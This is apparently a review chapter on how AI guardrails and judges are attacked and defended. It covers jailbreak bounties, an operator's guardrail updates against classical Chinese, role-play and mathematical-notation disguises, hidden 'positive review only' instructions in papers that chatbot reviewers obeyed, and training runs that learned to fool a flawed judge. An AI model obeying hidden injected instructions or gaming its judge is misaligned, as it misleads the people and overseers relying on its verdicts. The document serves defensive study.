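For the successor system, Cunningham and colleagues reduced the set to eight questions and raised the maximum reward to between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The table compares four systems, ending with the one they consider ready for deployment.

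| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an undefended model gives. Cunningham and colleagues say this system was the most robust of those they evaluated.

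The ranking is less certain than it looks because it rests on very few successes. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with a 48% chance of one or none. At the oldest system's rate, that chance would still be about 12%. The programmes also differed in their questions, their rewards and the main model behind the classifiers. If attackers found successful attacks at random and at a constant rate, finding none in 1,736 hours would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of about one every 580 hours.

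In the bounty for the two-stage version, no participant found an attack on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty with no winner therefore shows only that the participants didn't find an attack with the time and tools they had.

AISI's experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems that developers released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the safeguards against biological misuse in one of them, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives further comparisons from the institute's work:

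| What differs | Quickest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Subject of the request, same model | 10 minutes | About 5 hours, for biological misuse |
| Provider | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

More recently, the institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version.

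Davies calls expert time a rough metric. The seven hours don't include the two years his team had already spent developing techniques on other systems, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. This difference in experience probably explains much of the contrast with Anthropic's programmes, where participants spent thousands of hours and seldom succeeded. A specialist with tested tools gets much more done in an hour than a capable newcomer, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

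In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. Davies attributes the large improvements in resistance to companies' investment in particular safeguards, mostly against biological misuse. An attacker interested in a less protected subject may face little of that added difficulty.

Companies are also spending more on the search for attacks. Gray Swan's new public contest offers $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes using more than 700,000 GPU hours to find universal jailbreaks automatically. A developer has a large advantage over outside attackers in such a search because it can use its own model's weights and scores and doesn't have to worry about bans. However, the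 number of hours doesn't show how many weaknesses remain.

### Whether secrecy is a barrier or a delay

Keeping weights and scores secret is a barrier to attackers with little money or skill. They can't run the optimisation that broke 70% of Gao's cases, and they may lose their account long before they learn much from labels. This secrecy is more of a delay for a well-funded expert, given that AISI has succeeded against every system it has tested.

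Keeping a safeguard's general design secret seems to matter less than keeping its weights and scores secret. The participants in Anthropic's 2025 programme knew the design but lacked the weights and scores, and they didn't find a universal jailbreak. Weights and scores are more useful to an attacker and easier for an operator to keep secret.

Benchmark judges can't be protected this way, because other researchers need them to reproduce results. Anyone can download the HarmBench classifier and optimise against it, including a developer who wants its own model to look safe. Secrecy also makes outside checks harder. Gao could measure the classifier's weakness only because its weights were public, so a similar weakness in a secret judge could go unreported.

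Knowledge of an attack can also spread. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI. One of its four scores rates ease of discovery. A jailbreak scores 0 if finding it takes heavy spending, special access or specialised infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up. Publication could therefore move the same jailbreak from 0 to 3 in a day. This is in effect what happened with the public weakness that let AISI's expert succeed in 10 minutes. Later attackers spend almost nothing on discovery, which in Vassilev's terms removes the fixed cost that made the exploit unprofitable.

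Withholding the details of an attack slows down attempts to reproduce it. AISI withheld parts of its automated attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Less skilled attackers would presumably need longer. Anthropic and OpenAI used the time before publication to develop specific countermeasures.

Such delays can be valuable even if every safeguard eventually fails. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders recognising a dangerous capability and malicious users being able to exploit it. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare, for example by fixing software weaknesses before attackers can use the same models to find them. The buffer ends when an open model with the same capability is released, because attackers can then use it instead of the guarded system. AISI expects the cost of building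 such a model to keep falling, so even the strongest safeguard on a hosted chatbot may protect against a given capability for only a limited time.

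## Evidence from judges and guardrails in use

Most public information about attacks on deployed guardrails comes from the companies that run them, because only they can see the traffic, and they choose which cases to report. Outsiders can test a commercial judge through its public interface or search for attacks in public texts such as research papers.

### Sangfor's production guardrail

Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, sells a guardrail, a safety classifier with 1.7 billion parameters that screens requests and answers for its customers. The first version went into production on 30 March 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors at Sangfor, describes how the company updated the guardrail between April and June.

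Fifteen new threats required an update during this period. Some were subjects missing from the training data, such as help with gambling. Others were familiar harmful requests in a new form, and the paper gives results for three of these forms: classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical notation.

For each update, Sangfor's staff confirm the threat and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless texts of the same kind. The system keeps every text that the current guardrail misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus some easier ones, and trains a new version on everything kept so far. It deploys this version only if F1 on the new threat reaches 95% and F1 on every earlier threat falls by no more than five points. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier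 manual process.

Ming and colleagues tested each version on customer traffic and on attacks reproduced from published research. They report only F1 for most tests, but the reproduced sets contain only harmful texts, so precision is 100% and the detection rate follows from F1:

detection rate = F1 / (2 − F1)

In the table, "before" refers to the version just before the update for that threat.

| Change of form | F1 on customer traffic, before | After | Reproduced attacks caught, before | After |
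|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7% | 96.7% | 60% | 89% |
| Role-play | 87.3% | 98.4% | 80% | 96% |
| Mathematical notation | 68.7% | 97.0% | 63% | 86% |

Flagging every text would give an F1 score of 70% on the classical Chinese traffic, 80% on the role-play traffic and 62% on the mathematical notation. The guardrail's earlier scores were only three to eight points higher. The updates improved the guardrail a great deal, even on published attacks that Sangfor had not used in training, but it still missed 14% of the reproduced attacks in mathematical notation.

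For role-play requests in the traffic set, the paper reports that the March version caught 97.4% of the 1,260 harmful ones but also flagged 66.9% of the 643 harmless ones. The updated version caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones, so the main effect of the update on this traffic was to reduce the blocking of harmless role-play. The March version missed 30% of the reproduced role-play attacks, so its low miss rate on customer traffic did not carry over to another style of role-play.

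Training on one way of altering text did little to help with another. F1 on mathematical notation rose only from 58.0% to 68.7% over five updates for other threats, including two threats that also changed the form of the text. It then rose to 97.0% after an update for mathematical notation. Oblakov and colleagues saw a similar pattern with altered Russian text, where their classifier seemed to learn particular substitutions.

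The paper also offers a rough test of the prediction that larger models have fewer decoding failures but not necessarily fewer influence failures. Ming and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family on the data used for the March version. Its F1 on customer traffic was 16 points higher for classical Chinese and 12 points higher for mathematical notation, but only one point higher for role-play, which fits the prediction. On the reproduced attacks, however, the larger model caught only five percentage points more of the classical Chinese and did no better on the other two. A newer 2-billion-parameter model matched the larger model on the classical Chinese traffic, so size can't be the only factor.

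Sangfor's automated process failed on one of the fifteen threats, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over after the second attempt. According to the paper, the language models that write the training examples are also weak in such languages. Guardrails may therefore be hardest to fix automatically in the languages where they are easiest to evade.

The operator selected these cases, built the test sets from its own traffic and reported the results. Ming and colleagues released the test sets, so other researchers can check the scores but not how common the attacks were. The paper does not report how much traffic was screened, how many harmful requests passed, or how often the chatbots behind the guardrail complied. It is also unclear how many of the requests came from real attackers, because Sangfor's staff collect new techniques from their own red-team exercises,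 research papers and security forums as well as from customers' feedback.

The test-set scores don't show how often the guardrail misses harmful requests in live traffic. The paper describes the sets as harmful requests that the guardrail let through and harmless ones that it wrongly flagged, plus some harmless cases written by staff. But the March version caught nearly all the harmful role-play requests, so either that set includes many requests that no version let through, or the description is wrong.

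### Alibaba Cloud's judge service

Li and colleagues, who developed RobustJudge, also tested PAI-Judge, an Alibaba Cloud service that grades text, and a variant called PAI-Judge Plus. Both score accuracy, fluency, consistency, relevance and helpfulness from 0 to 10, and give an overall score.

The researchers first tried six attacks from their earlier tests, five with fixed templates and one that searches for effective wording. These changed the scores only slightly. An optimised search tailored to the service did not reliably raise the scores by itself, but combining it with a second technique changed them substantially.

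The test used a single example, so it can't show how often either result would occur. Alibaba doesn't disclose the service's model versions, prompts or defences, so Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the standard attacks failed because the service filtered them out or because the judge ignored them. They shared their findings with the team that runs the service.

In the same paper, standard attacks did much better against open judges, but the difference may be smaller than it seems. A rise of one point out of ten could count as a success on the open judges but as a minor change on PAI-Judge. The researchers also transferred only six attacks, which did not include the combined attack that ranked first against open judges.

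Still, the contrast is a reason not to apply success rates from open models directly to a commercial service, which may have defences that an open model on a researcher's computer lacks. It is also a reason for operators to test a service with more than published attacks, since a service that resists those may still be vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

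Conferences and journals ask researchers to review and score submitted papers. Some reviewers give the paper to a chatbot, often against the rules. An author can hide an instruction in the paper, and the chatbot may follow it because it reads the paper and the reviewer's request as one text.

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported such instructions in 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal review) from 14 institutions in eight countries. Ten days later, the journal Nature reported finding 18 such preprints, all related to computer science, with authors at 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*.

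Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the preprint site arXiv for typical phrases and found 18 papers whose authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in white or tiny text. The instructions in ten papers asked only for a positive review, three asked for a recommendation to accept, and two asked for both. The other three gave a detailed outline of which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Seven papers used identical wording, which suggests that their authors copied it from one another or from a common source.

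The close agreement between these counts doesn't mean that the searches found nearly every case. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches:

estimated total = first count × second count / number in both

If Lin's 18 papers include all 17 of Nikkei's, the estimate is 17 × 18 / 17, or 18. But the method assumes that the two searches are independent and every case is equally easy to find. Repeating a search for known phrases won't find instructions that are worded differently.

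Another reason Lin regards the count as a lower bound is that an author can include an instruction in the version sent to a conference, where it might affect the result, and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Submission systems are private, so outsiders see only the papers whose authors forgot to remove the instruction or didn't bother. The same searches found no such instructions on four other preprint sites or in published, peer-reviewed papers.

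Some authors admitted that the practice was inappropriate, and one planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended it as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin finds this hard to believe, because a neutral instruction would be enough to expose a chatbot, yet all the instructions in these papers favoured their authors.

### How conferences responded

The machine learning conference ICML declared in 2025 that hiding an instruction to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct. In the statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers compare it to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer is not supposed to accept. They consider it acceptable to hide instructions in order to detect AI use.

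The following year, the conference organisers themselves hid an instruction in each submitted paper telling any chatbot to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use the right pair by chance. They acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and a person checked every suspicious review.

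The trap exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people. Many of these reviewers had submitted papers on condition that they review other papers, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result.

These 795 reviews are probably the largest confirmed set of cases where a language model followed an instruction hidden in a text it was reviewing. The instruction was harmless, though, and a model that adds two odd phrases to a review may still refuse a hidden instruction to change its verdict. In the organisers' tests before the deadline, most frontier models followed the harmless instruction more than 80% of the time.

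The true number of violations was higher than the 795 detected. If models followed the instruction 80% of the time and every offender pasted the chatbot's answer without editing it, there were about 990 violations. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could avoid detection by removing the instruction or rewriting the answer, and reviewers could read about the trap for almost the entire review period. The organisers don't report how many reviews came from people who had agreed not to use AI, so the violation rate in that group is unknown.

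NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions for reviewers' chatbots in 2026. Its organisers told The Transmitter that discussing the details would make the method less effective (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist and reviewer for the conference, objected that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on.

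AAAI, a third AI conference, instead added an official AI review to the human ones. According to Lin, these AI reviews contain no scores, which are what an attacker would most want to change. A hidden instruction could still influence the written comments.

### Effects on review scores

Later experiments found effects ranging from almost nothing to several points. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that adding a hidden request for a positive review to 1,441 papers raised the average AI rating by about 0.35 points, to 7.21, but hardly changed the topics raised in the reviews. Lin cites an earlier experiment by Ye and colleagues in which the average rose from 5.34 to 7.99. That experiment started from lower scores and used more detailed instructions about strengths and weaknesses, either of which could explain the larger effect.

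An instruction inserted in a paper can do little to raise its rating if the AI reviewer already rates most papers highly. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test in which an instruction taken from real preprints had no clear effect on GPT-4o, because the model already gave the papers very high ratings. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), simple instructions raised acceptance rates to as much as 100%, but many of the models already accepted more than 95% of papers without them.

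Papers with low scores are therefore a better test. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that a hidden instruction raised the scores of 76% of low-scoring papers when Gemini 3 Flash reviewed them, and 68% when GPT-4o-mini did. The results varied between models and conferences. Some scores would probably have risen on a second run without the instruction, since AI reviews of the same paper can differ.

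The reviewer's request can also affect whether hidden instructions work. In an informal test, the instructions didn't change a chatbot's output when Lin explicitly asked for a negative review or for criticism. This resembles the finding that a stricter rubric protected GPT-4o-mini from misleading framing.

An author may not need a hidden instruction to raise a paper's AI review score. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of this research, cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points. The plain hidden request raised them by slightly less, 0.35 points, although the experiments used different papers and models. Rewriting is also much harder to police, because authors are expected to present their work well and a conference can't search for a suspicious phrase.

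How much a hidden instruction affects a paper's chance of acceptance depends on how many reviewers use AI. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* mentions a 2025 conference that judged 21% of its reviews likely to be AI-generated. At that rate, a paper with four independent reviewers has a 61% chance of receiving at least one such review (1 − 0.79⁴). If a hidden instruction raises one of the four scores by 0.35 points, the paper's average rises by only 0.09. If it raises the score by 2.65 points, as in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, the average would rise by 0.66, which could decide a borderline case.

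None of these studies shows that a hidden instruction got a real paper accepted. To show that, a conference would have to find the instruction in the submitted version, establish which reviewers used AI and estimate the scores they would have given otherwise.

### What field evidence cannot show

People can report an evasion only if they notice it. Sangfor's automated search for unfamiliar harmful subjects alerts staff only after finding at least 30 similar conversations, so an attacker who succeeds once and stops would probably not trigger it. The company relies on people to find examples of new disguises because it considers automated detection unreliable. Reported cases therefore overrepresent attacks that many people repeat and attacks that are easy to recognise.

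Calculating a miss rate requires the total number of harmful requests, which even a complete list of known evasions doesn't provide. A thousand evasions would be a miss rate of 1% if there were 100,000 harmful requests, but 50% if there were 2,000. Operators rarely publish this total. Cunningham and colleagues reported a rare figure from live traffic, a 0.05% flag rate for Anthropic's system, but a flag rate doesn't show how many harmful requests the system missed.

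Conferences publish more figures, but not always the relevant ones. ICLR (2026), another machine learning conference, reported 19,525 submissions, 76,139 reviews and 779 papers rejected for breaking rules on procedure or content. It didn't report how many papers contained hidden instructions, so readers can't tell whether the organisers found none, didn't look, or didn't publish what they found.

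An operator could estimate how many harmful requests its guardrail misses by having people review a random sample of the traffic it passed. If one passed request in 10,000 were harmful, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and far more to measure the rate accurately. This would be expensive and expose private conversations. The reviewers could also make some of the same mistakes as the guardrail, as one of Gao's annotators did.

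## Tests of defences

Operators can't see most of what their guardrails miss, so the evidence on defences comes mainly from experiments. Many of these experiments test a defence against attacks that predate it. A real attacker can study the defence or keep trying until an attack succeeds, so good results against older attacks may overstate the protection.

### Decoding and normalising text

One defence against encoding is normalising, which means converting text to a standard form before checking it, for example by undoing known encodings and removing stray symbols. Reflex-Guard's decoder worked on Base64, the only encoding tested.

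In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) also tested formats that a guard was not designed to handle. Their guard checks the outgoing messages of an AI agent (a model that can use tools) and blocks any message that would send a secret to an untrusted address. They attacked the guard knowing exactly how it worked. The table shows how often the agent, which ran on GPT-4o, leaked the secret.

| Guard | Forms the normalising guard anticipated | Other encodings |
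|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| Searches for the secret as plain text | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Normalises the message, then searches | 0% | 33.3% |

The normalising guard stopped every attempt in a form it was designed to handle, but none of the other attempts that would have worked without it. The 33.3% is an average over only three encodings, so a different three could have given a very different figure.

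This guard had an easier task than a judge because it was given the exact string to look for. But a capable judge might decode an unfamiliar format by itself, which a string search can't do. The result therefore applies best to small classifiers. It is also weak evidence about false alarms, since the secret was an artificial string that ordinary messages never contain.

### Prompts and rubrics

Changing a judge's prompt takes almost no effort. Li and colleagues, who developed RobustJudge, divided judge prompts into six components, such as the judge's role, the criteria and the request for an explanation. Starting from the Arena-Hard prompt, they changed one component at a time and kept the version that best resisted a fake-completion attack. They chose the prompt using one judge, OpenChat 3.5, on translations from Chinese to English, then tested it on other judges, languages and attacks.

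The table gives the average success rate of three attacks (fake completion, fake reasoning and the combined attack) in pairwise tests.

| Judge | Simple prompt | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 15% | 10% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 62% | 44% | 18% |

The tuned prompt consistently outperformed the existing ones for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, but OpenChat, the judge Li and colleagues used for tuning, did better with two of the existing prompts. Their conclusion that the tuned prompt is consistently better doesn't hold for every judge they tested. A developer therefore can't assume that a robust prompt stays robust when the language or the judge changes.

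The best evidence for safety judges comes from tests by Zhou and colleagues, in which a stricter rubric made GPT-4o-mini much harder to mislead. Rahman and Kim found that the wording of their agent's confidentiality policy had a similarly large effect. Under a short policy, attacks that presented the leak as a routine step succeeded 31.9% of the time. A policy that listed forbidden actions and also banned sending the secret "in any form" stopped all 120 attempts. When the policy included the list but not the general ban, attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time.

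Both results suggest that a broad rule protects better than a list of known tricks, but they don't show how well the new wording would work against an attacker who had read it. Rahman and Kim tried further framings, but these failed even under the short policy, so they were no test of the stronger one.

Quality judges were harder to manipulate when asked to compare two texts instead of scoring one. A guardrail would need a second text to make such a comparison. This could be a fixed borderline example, although none of these studies tried that.

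### Filters, detectors and boundaries

Li and colleagues compared eight defences for judges of translations. Three reject suspicious texts before the judge reads them. A perplexity filter measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model and rejects the text if its score exceeds a threshold. A windowed version applies the same test to each part of the text. The third defence uses a separate language model to check for manipulation.

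The other five defences change what the judge reads. Re-tokenisation changes how words are split into tokens, which can break up an attack that depends on exact wording. Of the remaining four, one adds delimiters, one repeats the instructions after the text, one warns the judge about manipulation, and one uses a version of StruQ, which puts instructions and data in separate fields and removes forged markers.

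For the three filters, "ordinary judging preserved" in the table means the share of harmless texts they accepted. For the rest, it means how little scores on unaltered texts changed. The row for no defence is derived from the reductions the paper reports.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary judging preserved | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% | None |
| Re-tokenisation | 16.8% | 29.7% | Almost none |
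| Windowed perplexity filter | 21.7% | 40.0% | One small-model run per window, plus one |
| Separate detector | 27.3% | 66.7% | One model call |
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% | Two small-model runs |
| StruQ adaptation | 59.8% | 84.1% | Almost none |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% | Almost none |
| Warning | 61.8% | 93.0% | Almost none |
| Repeated instructions | 63.8% | 92.2% | Almost none |

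Delimiters, warnings and repeated instructions gave no protection. The StruQ adaptation seems to have had a different baseline, since the paper reports that it reduced the attack success rate by 6.5 points, which implies a rate of 66.3% without it. This version changed only the format, whereas the original StruQ also trains the model to treat the fields separately.

Re-tokenisation stopped the most attacks but ruined most ordinary judging. To choose between the defences, Li and colleagues average the share of attacks that still succeed and the share of ordinary judging lost, so a lower score is better. The separate detector scores best of the defences, at 30.3%, but using no defence would score slightly better, at (59.7% + 0%) / 2, or 29.9%.

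That measure gives equal weight to the two error rates, but attacks are usually a small share of the texts a guardrail screens. If 100 of 10,000 texts were attacks, then at the rates in the table the detector would stop about 32 attacks that would otherwise succeed and reject 3,300 harmless texts, or about 100 for each attack stopped. The rejection rate is very uncertain, though, because the acceptance rates and their spread are consistent with a test of only five harmless texts in each of six translation directions.

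A detector with a narrower task can do much better. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o-mini whether a web page contained an instruction to disclose, encode or transmit a secret. The model flagged all 80 pages that disguised such an instruction as a routine step, and no clean pages. They regard this as an upper bound because the detector's prompt described the attack it was looking for. They also didn't try to hide the instruction from the detector. A harmless article about such attacks would be a harder test of false alarms than a clean page.

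Using several filters together helps less than the individual results suggest. Maloyan and Namiot tested a perplexity check, a search for typical injection phrases and a trained classifier. An attack that searched for effective wording evaded them 58.4%, 63.7% and 67.5% of the time, respectively. If the filters missed attacks independently, 25% would evade all three, but 42.1% did. For a plain command, the expected figure was 6% and the actual figure was 18.5%. The filters must have tended to miss the same attacks.

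### Stronger separation of instructions and data

A developer can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, rather than rely on marks in the prompt. SecAlign does this by fine-tuning a model to follow instructions from only one of two input channels. Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign on an agent that ran on Llama 3.1 8B and read web pages containing disguised instructions.

| Defence | Secret leaked |
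|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Separate channel for the web page | 38.8% |
| Separate channel and SecAlign training | 32.5% |
| Planner and reader kept apart | 0% |

Each result comes from a single run, and two identical runs of another test in the paper gave 31.9% and 40.0%, so the difference between the two separate-channel results could easily be due to chance. SecAlign worked against a plain command, which the untrained model obeyed in all 20 trials and the trained model in none. The trained model apparently learned to ignore text that looks like an outside command but not text that looks like part of the task. This weakness would matter for a judge, because a false claim about an answer's purpose contains no command to ignore.

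The successful defence divides the agent in two. One part plans and acts but never sees the web page, and the other reads the page but never has the secret. The divided agent kept 90% of its usefulness in a small test of ten tasks. This separation can't protect a verdict in the same way, because the part that reads the text must also judge it, so an attacker who influences that part also influences the verdict. An operator can still use separation to limit what else a misled judge can do, for example by giving it no access to tools or private data.

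### Retraining on discovered failures

Unit 42, the research lab of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built AdvJudge-Zero, an automated tool that finds short, ordinary-looking strings that make a judge approve what it should reject. In March 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported the lab's claims that the tool succeeded 99% of the time and that retraining judges on the strings it found could reduce the success rate to near zero. Unit 42 also promotes the company's security products in its post about the tool, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the problem as serious and solvable.

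In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) retrained a judge called Omni-Judge, reducing its false positive rate, here the share of wrong answers it accepted, from 32.3% to 10.0%. Most of the improvement carried over to 3,954 newly discovered attack strings, against which the judge still accepted 12.3% of wrong answers.

The 12.3% false positive rate has to be read in light of how the team found the new strings. If they attacked the original judge, the result tests whether the retraining generalised. Only a search against the retrained judge would measure what an attacker who adapts to the defence can achieve. The rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the retrained judge rejects correct answers, because a judge can lower its false positive rate by rejecting more answers of every kind.

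The very high success rates in the paper come from tests in which the string replaced the whole answer. The judges accepted more than 90% of these answers in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. When the team added the strings to an existing answer, the rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. These lower figures are more relevant to guardrails, because someone attacking a safety judge has to keep the harmful text.

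Blocking unusual strings would take fewer resources than retraining, but it wouldn't work for every judge. Excluding strings that looked artificial cut Omni-Judge's false positive rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. Qwen3-30B's rate stayed at 94.5%, because ordinary text also caused false positives.

In the most demanding test, Li, Wu and Liu used the judge, Qwen3-30B, to train another model on mathematics problems, rewarding each answer the judge accepted. With the original judge, some runs collapsed because the model learned to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepted. With the retrained judge, no runs collapsed in this way. Each condition had ten runs. Because this training rewards any answer the judge accepts, it is in effect an unintentional search for new weaknesses, but it covers only those that a model is likely to find while learning mathematics.

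Sangfor's updates did little against altered forms of the attack they hadn't covered, so retraining seems to work best when it is continuous. The burden on the operator depends on how quickly they find new failures and how many ordinary verdicts each update changes.

### Committees

A committee of judges can take a majority vote, so an attacker has to mislead most of them with the same text. If an attack misleads each of seven judges with probability p, and the judges err independently, the chance that it misleads at least four is:

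P(majority misled) = Σ C(7, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(7−k), for k = 4 to 7

C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of seven. If p is 30%, voting reduces the attack's success rate to 13%. But if p is 70%, voting raises the rate to 87%, because the majority is then usually wrong.

Shared weaknesses limit the gain from adding judges, even when each judge is good. If 10% of the attack texts mislead every judge for the same reason, perhaps because the judges' developers used similar training data, adding more judges can't bring the attack success rate below 10%. Safety judges do seem to share errors, as the audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found.

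The best-known results on committees come from quality judges. In a 2026 thesis, Maloyan reports that the search-based attack succeeded 39.4% of the time against three models, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven. The figures for five and seven models first appeared in a 2025 paper by Maloyan and Namiot, and Maloyan labels the thesis table as adapted from that paper. A survey by Al Masoud and colleagues also cites the 2025 results. The three publications therefore describe one experiment, and the later two don't replicate it.

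Maloyan measures the improvement from a baseline of 73.8%, the attack's success rate against Gemma 3 4B, the most vulnerable single judge. The attack succeeded only 42.9% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, the most resistant one. Using Claude 3 Opus alone would have given almost the same protection as a committee of three, with about a third as many model calls.

The results are also better than simple voting can explain. The attack succeeded against the five individually tested judges 59% of the time on average. If seven judges were each misled independently at that rate, the attack would mislead four or more of them 69% of the time. Maloyan acknowledges that the usual theorem in favour of majority voting doesn't cover this case, and suggests that an attack developed against one model transfers only partly to others. In the 2025 tests, 58.3% of successful search-based attacks transferred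 between open models and 35.2% from open models to GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus.

Another possible reason is that the committee didn't have to reach a verdict. Maloyan and Namiot required at least 60% agreement, or five votes out of seven. If the judges voted independently, five or more would be misled 40% of the time, which is much closer to the reported 19.3%. But when too few judges agree, a guardrail still has to either block the text, which adds false alarms, or pass it, which helps the attacker.

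The thesis also makes committees look better than filters by comparing different measures. It lists 42.1% as the attack success rate with all three filters, but in the 2025 paper this is the share of attacks that evaded the filters, and those attacks still had to mislead the judge. If GPT-4 were the judge and erred on 45.7% of the attacks that passed the filters, the overall success rate would be 42.1% × 45.7%, or about 19%, the same as for the seven-model committee. This assumes that attacks that evade the filters are neither more nor less likely than others to mislead the judge.

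Seven judges need about seven times as much computation as one, although Maloyan estimates that response time rises only slightly if they run in parallel. Choosing models from different families should reduce shared errors. The 2025 paper reports a statistically significant advantage for mixed committees, but the thesis calls the evidence preliminary and recommends a separate study. Neither work describes a search aimed at the whole committee, which an attacker who knew about the defence would try.

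### Reading the exchange and the model's activations

Anthropic's 2026 Constitutional Classifiers began with an exchange classifier, which Cunningham and colleagues designed to read requests and answers together. It checks the request first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the main model writes it, and can stop the answer partway through.

This classifier used 50% more computation than the previous system from 2025, which checked requests and answers separately. In a version that used less computation, a model about a third of the size read every exchange first and passed only the suspicious ones to the classifier. The smaller model accounted for about 77% of that version's total computation.

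The final system replaces the smaller model with a linear probe, a set of weights that turns the main model's activations into a score. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each token. At token t, the basic score is:

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t contains the activations from all the model's layers, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. The main model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

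The probe is harder to train than the formula suggests, because the training labels cover whole exchanges and the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange often starts harmlessly, and a probe trained to flag every token in it would learn to raise false alarms. The researchers therefore average the probe's logits over 16 tokens and give each position this weight in training:

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

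z_t is the averaged logit at position t, the sum covers all positions s, and τ is set to 1. If an exchange had only three positions, with logits of −3, 0 and 3, their weights would be 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%. Training thus concentrates on the places where the probe most suspects harm. If the exchange is harmless, a confident false alarm gets the same high weight and a large penalty.

In use, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe's logit at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. On about 7,000 stored red-teaming exchanges, attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the probe alone, and less often against the combination. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

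A probe may be especially useful against encoding. The main model has to understand a disguised request to answer it well, so its activations may reveal a meaning that a separate judge can't recover. Ball and colleagues' theorem on fast filters doesn't rule out probes, since it concerns filters that treat the model as a black box. But Cunningham and colleagues didn't report separate results for encoded text. Using a probe also requires access to the main model's internals.

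| System | Computation (previous system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

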